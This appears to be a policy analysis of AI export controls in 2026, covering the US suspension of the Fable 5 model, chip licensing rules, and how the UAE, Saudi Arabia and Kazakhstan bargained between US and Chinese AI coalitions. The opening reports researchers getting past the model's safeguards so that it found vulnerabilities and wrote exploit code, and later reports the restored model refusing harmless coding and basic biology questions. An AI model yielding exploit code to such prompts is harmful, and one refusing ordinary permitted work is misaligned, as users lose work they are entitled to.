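The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic argued that this was routine defensive work and that weaker models could do it. A senior official, speaking to Fox Business, instead blamed the company's response to the problem (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Jacob Helberg, the architect of Pax Silica, later defended the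 restrictions as a way to keep infrastructure safe, according to The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026).

Washington made its demands of Anthropic, not of any foreign government. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new safety filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models, quickly share information about new jailbreaks and provide computing power for government research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent the two weeks making sure Fable was in line with American interests (quoted in Bove 2026).

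Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. International partners in the Mythos programme waited longer, while Anthropic and the government discussed how to expand access. Foreign partners could reasonably conclude that American customers would regain access first after any future shutdown.

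The new filter on the restored Fable 5 blocked more harmless coding requests and sent them to the less capable Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that users soon complained about this and about the model's refusal to answer basic biology questions. A supplier can therefore make a hosted model worse for all its foreign users without formally ending their access, but it cannot do the same to a copy they have downloaded.

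### Alarm in allied capitals, but little sign of switching

The order cut off America's closest allies along with everyone else, and their politicians responded within days. In Britain, the MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. In France, the former prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI with electricity and warned that others could unplug infrastructure they controlled. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, collected these reactions four days after the order.

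The European Commission was more restrained. Its spokesperson acknowledged to Euronews (2026) that such models raise serious cybersecurity concerns. It also warned that restrictions must "not be discriminatory" (The Decoder). Henna Virkkunen, its digital chief, asked Washington for cooperation and said that Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk (Newman, 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*). The Commission was trying to regain access, so it had good reason not to threaten to leave.

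Advisers disagreed about the right response. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) treated the order as a step towards making such cut-offs normal, and proposed greater European autonomy. Some researchers interviewed by The Decoder wanted large joint investments in European models, while others thought Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. But a contract with Anthropic would not have prevented the suspension, because the company had to obey the order, so any promise of continued access would have to come from the US government.

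Some firms stood to gain from the alarm. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of Cohere, a Canadian AI developer whose models compete with Anthropic's, called the order a "massive wake-up call".

There is much less evidence that customers left. In *Total Recall*, Forrester considered substantial harm to companies unlikely because the models were only three days old and most companies had not yet built them into their products. Customers could also return to Anthropic's older models. A similar order against a model that hospitals or banks had used for a year would have done far more damage, so the mild result in June is weak evidence of how a longer suspension would work.

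Europe's main plan for technological independence predated the suspension. The Commission published its European Technological Sovereignty Package on 3 June, nine days before the order. The package aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years and envisages €422 billion of investment in technology over a decade. The Commission had not said exactly where the money would come from. Even then, only about 10 per cent of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European sovereignty standard. The European Parliament had already replaced Google with the French search engine Qwant, and Germany, France and the Netherlands had moved some public services off Microsoft's products.

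The French developer Mistral was reportedly discussing a $3.5 billion fundraising round in mid-June. Investors seldom negotiate most of a deal that size in four days, so the suspension probably did not cause the round, though it may have helped Mistral's case.

None of these accounts identifies a government that cancelled an American contract because of the order, or reports a measured fall in purchases. Public budgets and long contracts change slowly, so an effect could still appear. To look for one, researchers could compare each government's spending on American models before and after June 2026. They would need to separate new decisions from plans that were already under way, like the EU's.

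### Chips for Chinese customers

The United States used its control of hardware more deliberately in the autumn. Since 2023 it had required a licence to sell advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, and guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that the rule covered their subsidiaries worldwide (Crowell & Moring, 2026). But Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips in Malaysia over the internet.

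The regulation BIS published on 19 November closed this gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The requirement also covers customers headquartered in Macau or in other countries under an American arms embargo. BIS (2026) presented the measure as a way to align controls on remote access with controls on physical shipments.

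The regulation may force data-centre owners in swing states to turn away Chinese customers if they want to keep receiving American chips without needing a licence, which Washington could refuse. This is a better test of leverage than the suspension of Fable 5, because Washington is asking for something specific and can threaten to withhold something the owners need. But if the owners agree, they will only have changed which customers they serve, and their governments' foreign policy need not change.

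The regulation limits how much computing power Chinese companies can use, but an American or Malaysian company can still download a Chinese model and serve it to its own customers on American chips. Bresnick sees a contradiction in American policy because the spread of American infrastructure makes it easier for users around the world to reach Chinese models.

Over time, though, chip controls could slow the improvement of those models, because developers need large amounts of computing power to train each new version. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all overseas access to Nvidia chips. Recipients would keep the models they already have but wait longer for better ones. Washington can therefore worsen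 a recipient's outside option without restricting anything the recipient buys.

### China's own controls

Beijing may also limit what foreigners can get. China already has a catalogue of technologies whose export it bans or restricts. According to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*, companies need a licence to export "restricted" technologies but can export unlisted ones freely after registering the contract. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) notes that the list of restrictions is much longer than the list of bans.

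Chinese officials began discussing limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models in June 2026, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The options ranged from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) reports that regulators consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, all of which develop leading Chinese models.

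On 16 October China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, software agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

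The American order of June ended foreigners' access to models running on servers that the supplier controlled. Beijing's draft rules would leave that kind of access alone and instead regulate the installation of restricted models abroad, where China could no longer control them. If Beijing applied the rules strictly, a country could still use a restricted Chinese model over the internet, but might be unable to get its own copy, which would protect it from a later cut-off. It would then depend on Beijing about as much as users of Fable 5 depended on Washington.

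The simpler licensing for open-source exports suggests that China does not want to stop publishing models, and its commerce ministry has said that most AI technology will remain freely exportable. But swing states can no longer assume that future Kimi or DeepSeek models will be as easy to download as earlier ones.

### Does the power to cut off give the supplier more leverage?

When a supplier cuts off a hosted model, the harm is immediate but shrinks as users move to another one. Cutting off future chips does little harm at first but more each year, because the recipient can't buy enough elsewhere. A supplier that threatens to withdraw a model therefore needs a concession before the recipient adapts. A threat to withhold chips is more powerful, but only if the recipient believes the supplier will keep withholding them for years, despite lost sales and changes of government. The diffusion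 rule lasted four months, which gives recipients some reason to doubt that a supplier would.

The June suspension shows how a cut-off can encourage recipients to leave without increasing the supplier's leverage. It probably made Washington's threats more believable and its assurances less believable. In the invented example used for the bargaining condition, suppose the risk of losing access rises by ten percentage points whether the recipient refuses (from 0.6 to 0.7) or complies (from 0.1 to 0.2). The difference is still 0.5, so the most the recipient will concede is still 15. But a compliant recipient is now twice as likely to need its outside option, so improving that option from 70 to 90 is worth 4 to it (0.2 × 20) instead of 2 (0.1 × 20). If it makes the improvement, the most it will concede falls to 5.

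Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, made an argument similar to Nolan's, but without numbers. He thought the United States might gain leverage in the short term by acting alone, but could lead allies to rely less on American AI later. The short-term gain would require Washington to ask foreign governments for something, which it didn't do in June.

A future order could be more selective. The law firm Greenberg Traurig concluded in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that AI developers should now consider whether they need systems to check users' nationality. With such systems, Washington could cut off one country and leave its neighbours connected. This would make it easier to carry out a threat against that country and to reassure the rest. But the targeted government would find it hard to mistake the cutoff for a general security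 measure, so it would have a stronger reason to look for other suppliers.

Governments that want to escape this risk will find it easiest to replace models first, since some can be downloaded and switching is relatively cheap. But a country that stops using Anthropic's servers has to run a model somewhere else. Nolan cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the United States and China together control about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure. Most countries that want to run their own models will therefore need more chips, and for now most of those chips will be American. In the short run, withdrawing a model may shift foreign governments' dependence from American AI developers to American export licences.

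## What have countries offered AI access done so far?

Some countries that need American chips have already given Washington something in return. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has the longest record, because its main AI company began giving up Chinese technology in 2023. Kazakhstan instead joined both the American and Chinese coalitions within three weeks in 2026. The table covers these two and four other swing states.

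| Country | Bought American chips | Excluded Chinese technology | Complied with American requests | Foreign policy outside AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Yes, in large numbers | One company did, but telecoms operators didn't | Yes, on chip security | Kept up military exercises with China |
| Saudi Arabia | Yes | Very little | Yes, on chip security | Declined to recognise Israel in November 2025 |
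| Kazakhstan | Yes | No | Needs export licences | Works with both powers, as before |
| India | Yes | Yes, but before the AI offers | No clear case | Little sign of change |
| Malaysia | Yes | No | Yes, on chip smuggling | Little sign of change |
| Indonesia | Yes | No | No clear case | Joined BRICS, a group that includes China and Russia |

### One Emirati company drops its Chinese suppliers

G42 is an Abu Dhabi AI company chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. It used Huawei equipment and owned shares in Chinese technology companies, and American officials feared that advanced chips sold to G42 would end up helping China. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times* that G42 was phasing out Chinese hardware. "We cannot work with both sides," he said. A month later, the chairman of the US House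 committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider restricting exports to the company. By February 2024 G42 had sold its Chinese holdings, including a stake in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

Microsoft announced in April 2024 that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 in return for a minority stake and a board seat for its president, Brad Smith. G42 agreed to run its applications on Microsoft's cloud, and both companies gave security assurances under an agreement negotiated with the American and Emirati governments. G42 had given up its Chinese suppliers before Microsoft invested, when it faced both the threat of export restrictions and the prospect of a deal.

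This was both exclusion and compliance, but it applied only to G42. Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investor overseen by Sheikh Tahnoon, reportedly took over the fund that had managed G42's Chinese investments. The UAE's two main telecoms operators kept working with Huawei.

American officials had asked for more in 2021 and failed. The UAE was negotiating to buy 50 F-35 fighters, and they wanted it to remove Huawei from its national network. The UAE suspended the talks that December. Replacing a national 5G network would have been expensive and a very public break with Beijing, while G42 could change its suppliers quietly. G42 also had more to lose by refusing, because it couldn't build a leading AI business without American chips, whereas the Emirati air force already had other modern jets and had just ordered 80 from France.

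### What the UAE got, and what it paid

The chips arrived slowly, and American companies received them first. The quantities in the table can't be added together because some are in "A100 equivalents", the number of older Nvidia A100s that would match the newer chips' computing power.

| Date | American decision | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| By January 2025 | The Biden administration licensed Microsoft to ship chips to its Emirati data centres | 21,500 A100 equivalents |
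| May 2025 | The two governments agreed a preliminary framework during President Trump's visit | Reportedly up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 |
| September 2025 | The Trump administration gave Microsoft further licences | 60,400 A100 equivalents |
| November 2025 | The Commerce Department authorised sales to G42 itself | Computing power equal to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s |

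G42 waited six months after Trump's visit for its own authorisation, which came with security and reporting requirements. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly held up some approvals until the UAE had settled the details of its investments in the United States. The UAE had promised in March 2025 to invest $1.4 trillion there over ten years.

Washington therefore used much of its bargaining power to get money. Wagner would have expected this, since a supplier that drives a hard economic bargain has less left to trade for political concessions. None of the publicly known terms required the UAE to change its position on Taiwan, Russia or any other issue outside technology.

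Even within AI, the UAE hasn't excluded China completely. In September 2025, Abu Dhabi's AI university and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and designed to run fast on chips from the American company Cerebras. G42 had given up Chinese hardware, but its engineers could still download a Chinese model for free.

### Emirati policy towards China outside AI

The UAE joined BRICS in January 2024, a month after Xiao said G42 had to choose. Six weeks after the Microsoft deal, the Emirati president, Mohamed bin Zayed, made a state visit to Beijing, where the UAE restated its support for the one-China principle. In July 2024, the Emirati and Chinese air forces trained together in Xinjiang, as they had the year before.

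Some evidence points the other way. In September 2024 the United States named the UAE a major defence partner, a status it had previously given only to India. The UAE joined Pax Silica in January 2026 and signed the coalition's San Francisco Declaration that November. The declaration commits its ten signatories to work together to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure from outside control. This infrastructure includes ports and communications networks, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). If the UAE limits Chinese companies' role in its ports to meet that commitment, it will go well beyond what G42 did.

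But the UAE was close to the United States long before it wanted AI chips. It hosts American forces at Al Dhafra air base, and it established relations with Israel in 2020 in a deal that Washington brokered. Its defence partnership continues this older relationship. The best evidence that chips had changed Emirati policy would be weaker military or diplomatic ties with China after 2023. The visits and exercises of 2024 suggest that those ties did not weaken, at least at first.

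### Saudi Arabia gets chips without recognising Israel

Saudi Arabia made a similar bargain with fewer concessions. In May 2024 the head of Alat, a state-owned technology manufacturer, said American officials had asked the company to keep its Chinese and American supply chains separate, and that it would divest from China if Washington asked. In May 2025 the kingdom founded Humain, a state-owned AI company, which quickly announced large purchases from Nvidia and AMD. The Commerce Department authorised sales to Humain in November 2025, on the same day as sales to G42 and up to the same limit.

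Chinese companies stayed in the Saudi market. Huawei and Alibaba offered cloud services from data centres in the kingdom, and in early 2025 the state oil company, Aramco, said it was running DeepSeek's model in its own data centre.

President Trump had also repeatedly urged Saudi Arabia to join the Abraham Accords, the agreements in which the UAE and other countries established relations with Israel. When Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited the White House on 18 November 2025, he said he wanted to join but first needed a clear path to a Palestinian state. The Commerce Department authorised Humain's chips the next day. It didn't use them to press for recognition of Israel, perhaps because it judged that the Saudi investments announced during the visit were enough. Two months earlier, Saudi Arabia and France had led a UN declaration on a Palestinian state, and the United States had voted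 against it.

### Kazakhstan joins both coalitions

Kazakhstan lies between Russia and China, and oil makes up about half of its exports. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, has made AI a national project, and the country has had an AI ministry since September 2025 and an AI law since January 2026. According to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, the government hopes AI will improve public services and the wider economy, and become an export industry.

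Kazakhstan's AI minister signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington in late June 2026. On 16 July, Kazakhstan was among the 29 founding signatories of WAICO in Shanghai. President Tokayev spoke second at the AI conference there the next day, ahead of the UN secretary-general, and began his speech in Mandarin.

Kazakhstan depends most on the United States for hardware. Both of its national supercomputers run on Nvidia H200 chips, and the first opened late because it was waiting for an American export licence. In June 2026 the ministry and the telecoms company Kazakhtelecom signed framework agreements with Firebird, an American data-centre developer, for a site at Ekibastuz. The minister says the site will have 100,000 graphics processors and cost $10 billion. It is under construction, and he plans to open 186 megawatts of capacity in 2027. Two of the main Kazakh-language models also use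 weights published by the American company Meta.

China supplies parts of several other layers. In *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda*, Alekeyev (2026) reports that the Chinese company 01.AI helped develop another national model, AlemLLM. He writes that Kazakhstan offers Washington a platform for promoting American AI rules and Beijing a presence in its institutions.

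This is Kazakhstan's usual foreign policy. Officials call it "multi-vector", meaning that the country seeks useful relations with rival powers without committing to any one of them. In 2025 it chose Russia's Rosatom to lead the construction of its first large nuclear power plant and China's national nuclear company for the second. That November it joined the Abraham Accords at Washington's invitation. It gave up little by joining, because it had recognised Israel since 1992.

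Kazakhstan could also withhold minerals that the United States wants. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) reports that the country mined about 40 per cent of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28 per cent of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors, more than any country except Canada. A Kazakh mining group also plans to produce 15 tonnes a year of gallium, a metal used in some chips. Because the United States wants to depend less on Chinese minerals, punishing Kazakhstan would also hurt the United States. Kazakhstan therefore has reverse leverage, as Pakistan did in the 1980s, though it comes from minerals rather than location.

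Neither China nor the United States appears to have punished Kazakhstan for joining both coalitions. China gave Tokayev a place of honour in Shanghai. American business with Kazakhstan continued, and on 2 October Firebird's local company signed an initial agreement with Kazakhtelecom and another partner to build a data centre. A stronger test of Washington's reaction will come when Firebird needs chips for the Ekibastuz site, because the United States can delay or refuse their export.

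### A letter that had not gone out

*US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (Reuters, 14 August 2026) reported on a draft letter from the US State Department to the 35 countries that had signed the American "AI Opportunity Statement" in June. The statement expresses a shared vision for AI and is looser than the Pax Silica declaration. The article described the letter as a warning that countries joining the rival camp would be excluded from the American-led coalition.

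The draft told countries that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft called signing the Pax Silica declaration a commitment, not just a "membership subscription". It warned against "duplicative initiatives" without naming China or WAICO. Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO, and its decision had reportedly alarmed officials in Washington.

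The draft was undated, and Reuters couldn't establish when the department would send it. Nearly three months later, on 9 November, Alekeyev wrote that the department still hadn't sent it and that its wording could change. His article is an opinion piece in a Kazakh newspaper, so it's weaker evidence than an official statement, but no later report of the letter being sent has emerged. The State Department declined to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents".

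The 35 governments therefore had no formal request to answer. Kazakhstan made no public comment and kept working with both sides. China argued that forcing countries to choose would hold back progress and serve nobody's interests, according to *US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race* (2026). In *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in November, the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily accused the Pax Silica countries of building an "exclusive small circle".

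Even if the department had sent the letter, its threat would have been weak. A country excluded from Pax Silica would lose access to shared projects and a share of whatever money the coalition provides, and little of that money is visible so far. The State Department announced in March 2026 that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund. But Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) could not establish from public records how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. It also could not confirm that anyone had won the award for a separate $50 million project to verify cargo, starting in Panama.

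Kazakhstan needs export licences to get the chips it needs, and it obtained them for its first supercomputer before Pax Silica existed. Pax Silica membership doesn't guarantee a licence either, as Singapore's experience shows.

Under the bargaining condition, a modest risk to chip licences would put more pressure on Kazakhstan than a strong threat of exclusion from Pax Silica. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country would lose 4 by leaving WAICO and 5 by being excluded from Pax Silica. If staying in WAICO raises the chance of exclusion by 0.6, the expected loss is 3 (0.6 × 5), so the country stays in both. Now suppose it would lose 40 by being cut off from American chips. If staying in WAICO raises the chance of that by only 0.15, the expected loss is 6 (0.15 × 40), so the country leaves WAICO. However, the reported parts of the draft do not mention licences.

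### Who has joined since

Pax Silica began with seven signatories in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. It had 25 by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) from ITIF, an American technology think tank. WAICO's 29 founders included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

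| | At launch | Mid-August 2026 | Latest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | 7 (December 2025) | 25 | 26 (October 2026) |
| WAICO | 29 (July 2026) | 38 | 38 (November 2026) |

WAICO's nine additional members signed within a month of its launch, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). Most or all of them must have decided to join before Reuters revealed the draft letter, so they were not reacting to it. In November China ratified the founding agreement, and a foreign ministry briefing still put the number of members at 38, according to Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (2026). WAICO may have stopped growing because the letter frightened other candidates, or because the countries most interested in it had already joined.

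Paraguay became Pax Silica's 26th signatory on 23 October. The announcement described using Paraguay's minerals and hydroelectric power for AI but included no companies, projects or sums of money, according to IANS's *Paraguay joins US-led AI infrastructure pact* (2026). Daily Baltic's *Budrys* (2026) reported that Lithuania said in September it also planned to join. Neither is a swing state, since Lithuania belongs to NATO and Paraguay recognises Taipei.

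Joining Pax Silica has been unpopular in at least one country. The Philippines, an American treaty ally, signed in April 2026 and plans a 4,000-acre industrial hub north of Manila for the coalition. Farmers' groups fear losing their land, and others object to foreign influence. Tens of thousands of people had joined protests by mid-November, according to *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026). In May the head of the state agency responsible for the site said the United States had asked for the hub to operate under American law and the Philippines had refused. Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads Pax Silica, denied seeking diplomatic immunity for its staff. An AI project can evidently provoke domestic opposition before it produces the firms and engineers who would defend it.

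### India, Malaysia and Indonesia

India joined Pax Silica in February 2026 and was one of the ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration. It had already banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps in 2020, after a deadly clash between Indian and Chinese soldiers on their border, and left Huawei out of its 5G trials in 2021. A shared threat explains India's exclusion of Chinese technology and its closer ties with Washington better than AI access does. Yet India belongs to BRICS and continued to buy Russian oil and weapons.

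Complying with American wishes did not spare Malaysia from new restrictions. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced a national AI system running on Huawei chips, then withdrew her remarks within a day or so. In July the government began requiring companies to get a permit before exporting or transshipping advanced American chips, which addressed a long-standing American complaint about smuggling to China. BIS still put Malaysia on the list of five countries that need new licences in November 2026. Malaysia's controls may not have worked well enough for BIS, but other governments could conclude that complying will not spare them either.

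Indonesia joined BRICS in January 2025 and was a founding member of WAICO, while its companies bought American hardware. In November 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the telecoms company Indosat had acquired about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for a data centre whose customer was an AI company in Shanghai. The arrangement was legal at the time, but the licensing rules of November 2026 now make such deals much harder.

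### Can middle powers gain by dealing with both sides?

Interconnected, a newsletter on technology and geopolitics, argued after Trump's visit in May 2025 that the Gulf's "swing vote" had moved decisively towards the United States, at least for the moment. It predicted that Gulf companies would remain demanding customers, because a country loses its bargaining power once a supplier can take its loyalty for granted. It suggested that Brazil, Malaysia or Nigeria could copy the strategy if they had enough capital and energy to offer.

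Shkurti Özdemir argues in *WAICO confronts Pax Silica* (2026) that the two coalitions recruit from different levels of the same supply chain, so a state can belong to both and use them to manage its dependence on others. The membership lists partly support her. Pax Silica includes Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which make chips or the machines that produce them, while many WAICO members mainly want training and affordable models. But Pax Silica also includes Costa Rica and Greece, which have no comparable role in chip production.

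Decode39, an Italian foreign affairs publication, disagrees in Italy's case, arguing that hedging is unworkable for a country with its own semiconductor industry. It says that if Italy hedged, it would still end up in someone else's supply chain and have no say over the standards. That supply chain would probably be China's, because China's terms are more attractive in the short run. Italy signed the Pax Silica declaration on 31 July. The argument is more persuasive for countries whose industries compete with China's than for Kazakhstan, which has no chip industry to protect.

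The record so far suggests hedging works when a country has something both powers want, such as Kazakhstan's uranium or the Gulf's money and cheap energy. Malaysia has a large data-centre industry, but its operators rely on imported chips, and dealing with both sides brought it closer American scrutiny. The advice to stay disloyal does not fully fit the UAE. G42 got its investment and chips only after it gave up Chinese suppliers, though the UAE kept its ties with both powers by letting that one company choose a side.

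Hedging is also easy while the coalitions require little of their members. The Times of Central Asia points out that what matters is what Kazakhstan has agreed to do through WAICO and whether that conflicts with particular Pax Silica projects. Bean notes that critics of Pax Silica call it unfocused and non-binding. Belonging to both bodies may become much harder if either starts sharing sensitive technology or setting binding standards.

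### Votes at the United Nations

The General Assembly's annual resolution against the American embargo on Cuba offers a limited test of whether chips affect votes. In October 2024, 187 countries supported the resolution and only the United States and Israel opposed it. American diplomats lobbied hard before the next vote, on 29 October 2025, and support fell to 165, with seven countries against and twelve abstaining. The UAE and Saudi Arabia were then waiting for the Commerce Department to authorise chips for G42 and Humain, so they had an unusually strong reason to please Washington. They still supported the resolution, as usual, and the department authorised the chips three weeks later.

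A single vote can't rule out an effect elsewhere, and Washington may never have linked this vote to chip access. But if the Gulf states were trading votes for chips, this one would have been easy to offer, since their support made no difference to the result.

Argentina and Paraguay did change sides, voting against the resolution in 2025. Both later joined Pax Silica, in June and October 2026. The selection problem applies here, because they had moved towards Washington before they joined, under presidents already friendly to it.

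Overall voting coincidence would also be misleading, because American votes changed. In 2025 the Trump administration began voting against resolutions that the United States had once accepted, including one in March that created an International Day of Peaceful Coexistence and passed by 162 votes to 3. Estimated ideal points would account for this change better, but they require several sessions of votes after each deal.

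One to three years is too short to show that any alignment will last. By December 2026, G42 had gone about three years without Chinese hardware suppliers, the Gulf chip agreements were 19 months old, and Kazakhstan had belonged to both coalitions for less than five months. The arrangement with G42 has survived a change of president in the United States, but it hasn't yet faced a change of government in the UAE or a serious rival offer.

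## Should AI exporters treat access as a lever over swing states?

The Gulf agreements brought the United States investment and security terms, but no public commitment from the UAE or Saudi Arabia about foreign policy. Washington could ask for more. In *The AI Export Dilemma*, Winter-Levy (2024), a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, drew on dozens of interviews with officials, academics and companies to describe three strategies. The United States could keep advanced AI within a small circle of allies, sell it as fast and as widely as possible, or trade it for concessions. Winter-Levy's examples of what Washington might demand in return for computing power include support in UN votes, access to military bases and an end to joint exercises with China.

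Since the Trump administration withdrew the diffusion rule, American policy has moved towards selling AI technology abroad, and much of the argument is now about what to ask of the buyers.

### Sell fast, before China can

American companies face little competition to supply large data centres abroad, because China has not been able to make enough advanced chips to export many. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026) urges Washington to make American AI the default in allied countries and important swing states before that shortage ends. The foundation doubts that companies will do this without help, because many buyers can't judge what AI will be worth to them and exporters may prefer profitable customers to strategically important ones. It therefore wants the government to bring exporters together, negotiate with buyers and reduce the financial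 risk.

In *Making American AI Export Promotion Work*, Leicht expects early sales to lead to more sales, because wide use of American systems brings in revenue and experience that improve the hardware and software and attract more customers. In 2025, while officials were still designing the exports programme, he thought the United States had only a couple of years to establish itself before subsidised Chinese exports arrived. He also thinks many governments are wrong to believe that owning chips will make them independent, since they will still need replacement chips and someone else's models.

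The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* argues that the country with the largest community of developers and users will win. Its main historical example is mobile telephony, where the European GSM standard beat the American CDMA standard, arguably the better technology, because more companies adopted GSM. By 2014, GSM had over 90 per cent of the market. The institute fears that China will gain a similar advantage in Africa, where Transsion, the largest smartphone company, built models from DeepSeek and Alibaba into its phones in 2025.

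The GSM example supports a narrower conclusion than the institute draws. A country can keep using a technology long after it stops depending on the place that invented it. The GSM standard lasted, but some users left European suppliers, and Huawei became one of the largest sellers of GSM equipment.

Lu and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Other AI Race*, describe a kind of influence that reactors and fighter jets never had. People increasingly learn about the world through AI models, so a model that consistently presented China favourably could gradually change public opinion, especially if schools used it. Even a downloaded model could do this. Lu and Winter-Levy don't measure the effect, however, and earlier research on goodwill did not show that better opinions of a supplier changed government policy.

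### Sell on terms

Lu and Winter-Levy would set conditions in return for access, but usually only conditions related to technology. They want the United States to concentrate on a few large countries, including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. Companies there that receive many chips would have to remove Chinese networking equipment and cut ownership ties with American adversaries, and their governments would help enforce export controls. Lu and Winter-Levy expect larger demands, such as a full break with the Chinese economy, to backfire. If Washington refused to tolerate any Chinese technology, they argue, it might have to settle for small partners such as Costa Rica or Uruguay.

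Researchers Lennart Heim and Cullen O'Keefe, whom Winter-Levy cites, would limit the conditions further, to AI safety and security. For example, a buyer might have to report AI incidents and protect model weights from theft.

Others want wider bargains. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a recommendation to use chips as leverage for deals with swing states, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) proposed tailored agreements to draw Brazil and India closer to the United States. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) emphasize democracies, which they think have a narrow window to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. Fedasiuk (2026), in *AI Exports and the Dream of a “Tech West”*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, thinks the United States should export advanced computing power, but not to China.

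In comments to the Commerce Department in December 2025, the Institute for Progress favoured exporting cloud services run by American companies over selling chips. Cloud services can start sooner, grow with demand and bring in regular payments. The operator can also check who its customers are and cut off those who break the rules.

IFP recognises that buyers may see an attempt to build a long-term partnership as coercion. To reassure them, it suggests putting data centres in the buyer's country and using confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect data during processing. These measures could stop an American operator from reading a ministry's files, but the operator could still close the ministry's account.

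### Buyers look for a way out

The critics mostly accept that American AI is worth having. In *From consumers to code* (2025), three scholars at IMD, a Swiss business school, called its appeal "immense and undeniable". But they also warned, ten months before the suspension of Fable 5, that Washington could cut off a dependent country with "a flick of a switch". The Trump administration had just used access to American consumers to win trade concessions, and the scholars saw no reason to expect more restraint with AI. They advised other countries to build their own AI stack, form alliances and demand credible assurances.

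*What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), by the Berlin think tank Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi), offers two explanations of the programme. It may be a loosely planned reaction to the popularity of Chinese models. It may also give Washington more leverage, for instance if the government allows restricted technology only to countries that buy the rest of the American stack. GPPi thinks the truth is probably a mixture. It expects any American administration to use access as both reward and threat while American developers lead, and advises Europe to reduce some of its dependence. It also suggests that companies such as Nokia and SAP could benefit from joining American consortia.

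New Lines Institute's *Tech Stack Diplomacy* argues that American AI exports to the UAE may help create a competitor, because the UAE wants to develop its own AI and sell it across the Middle East.

### How hard AI is to replace

Advocates of promoting AI exports and their critics both expect buyers to find it hard to switch suppliers. Advocates welcome this as customer loyalty, while critics see it as a danger to the buyer. Both sides' arguments are more convincing for chips than for models, which are easier to replace.

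Even chips differ from arms in that buyers have to choose a supplier more often. A country that replaces its chips every five years makes six purchases during the thirty-year life of a fighter jet. At each purchase, the supplier can ask for something again, and the buyer can switch suppliers if a rival has a comparable chip by then.

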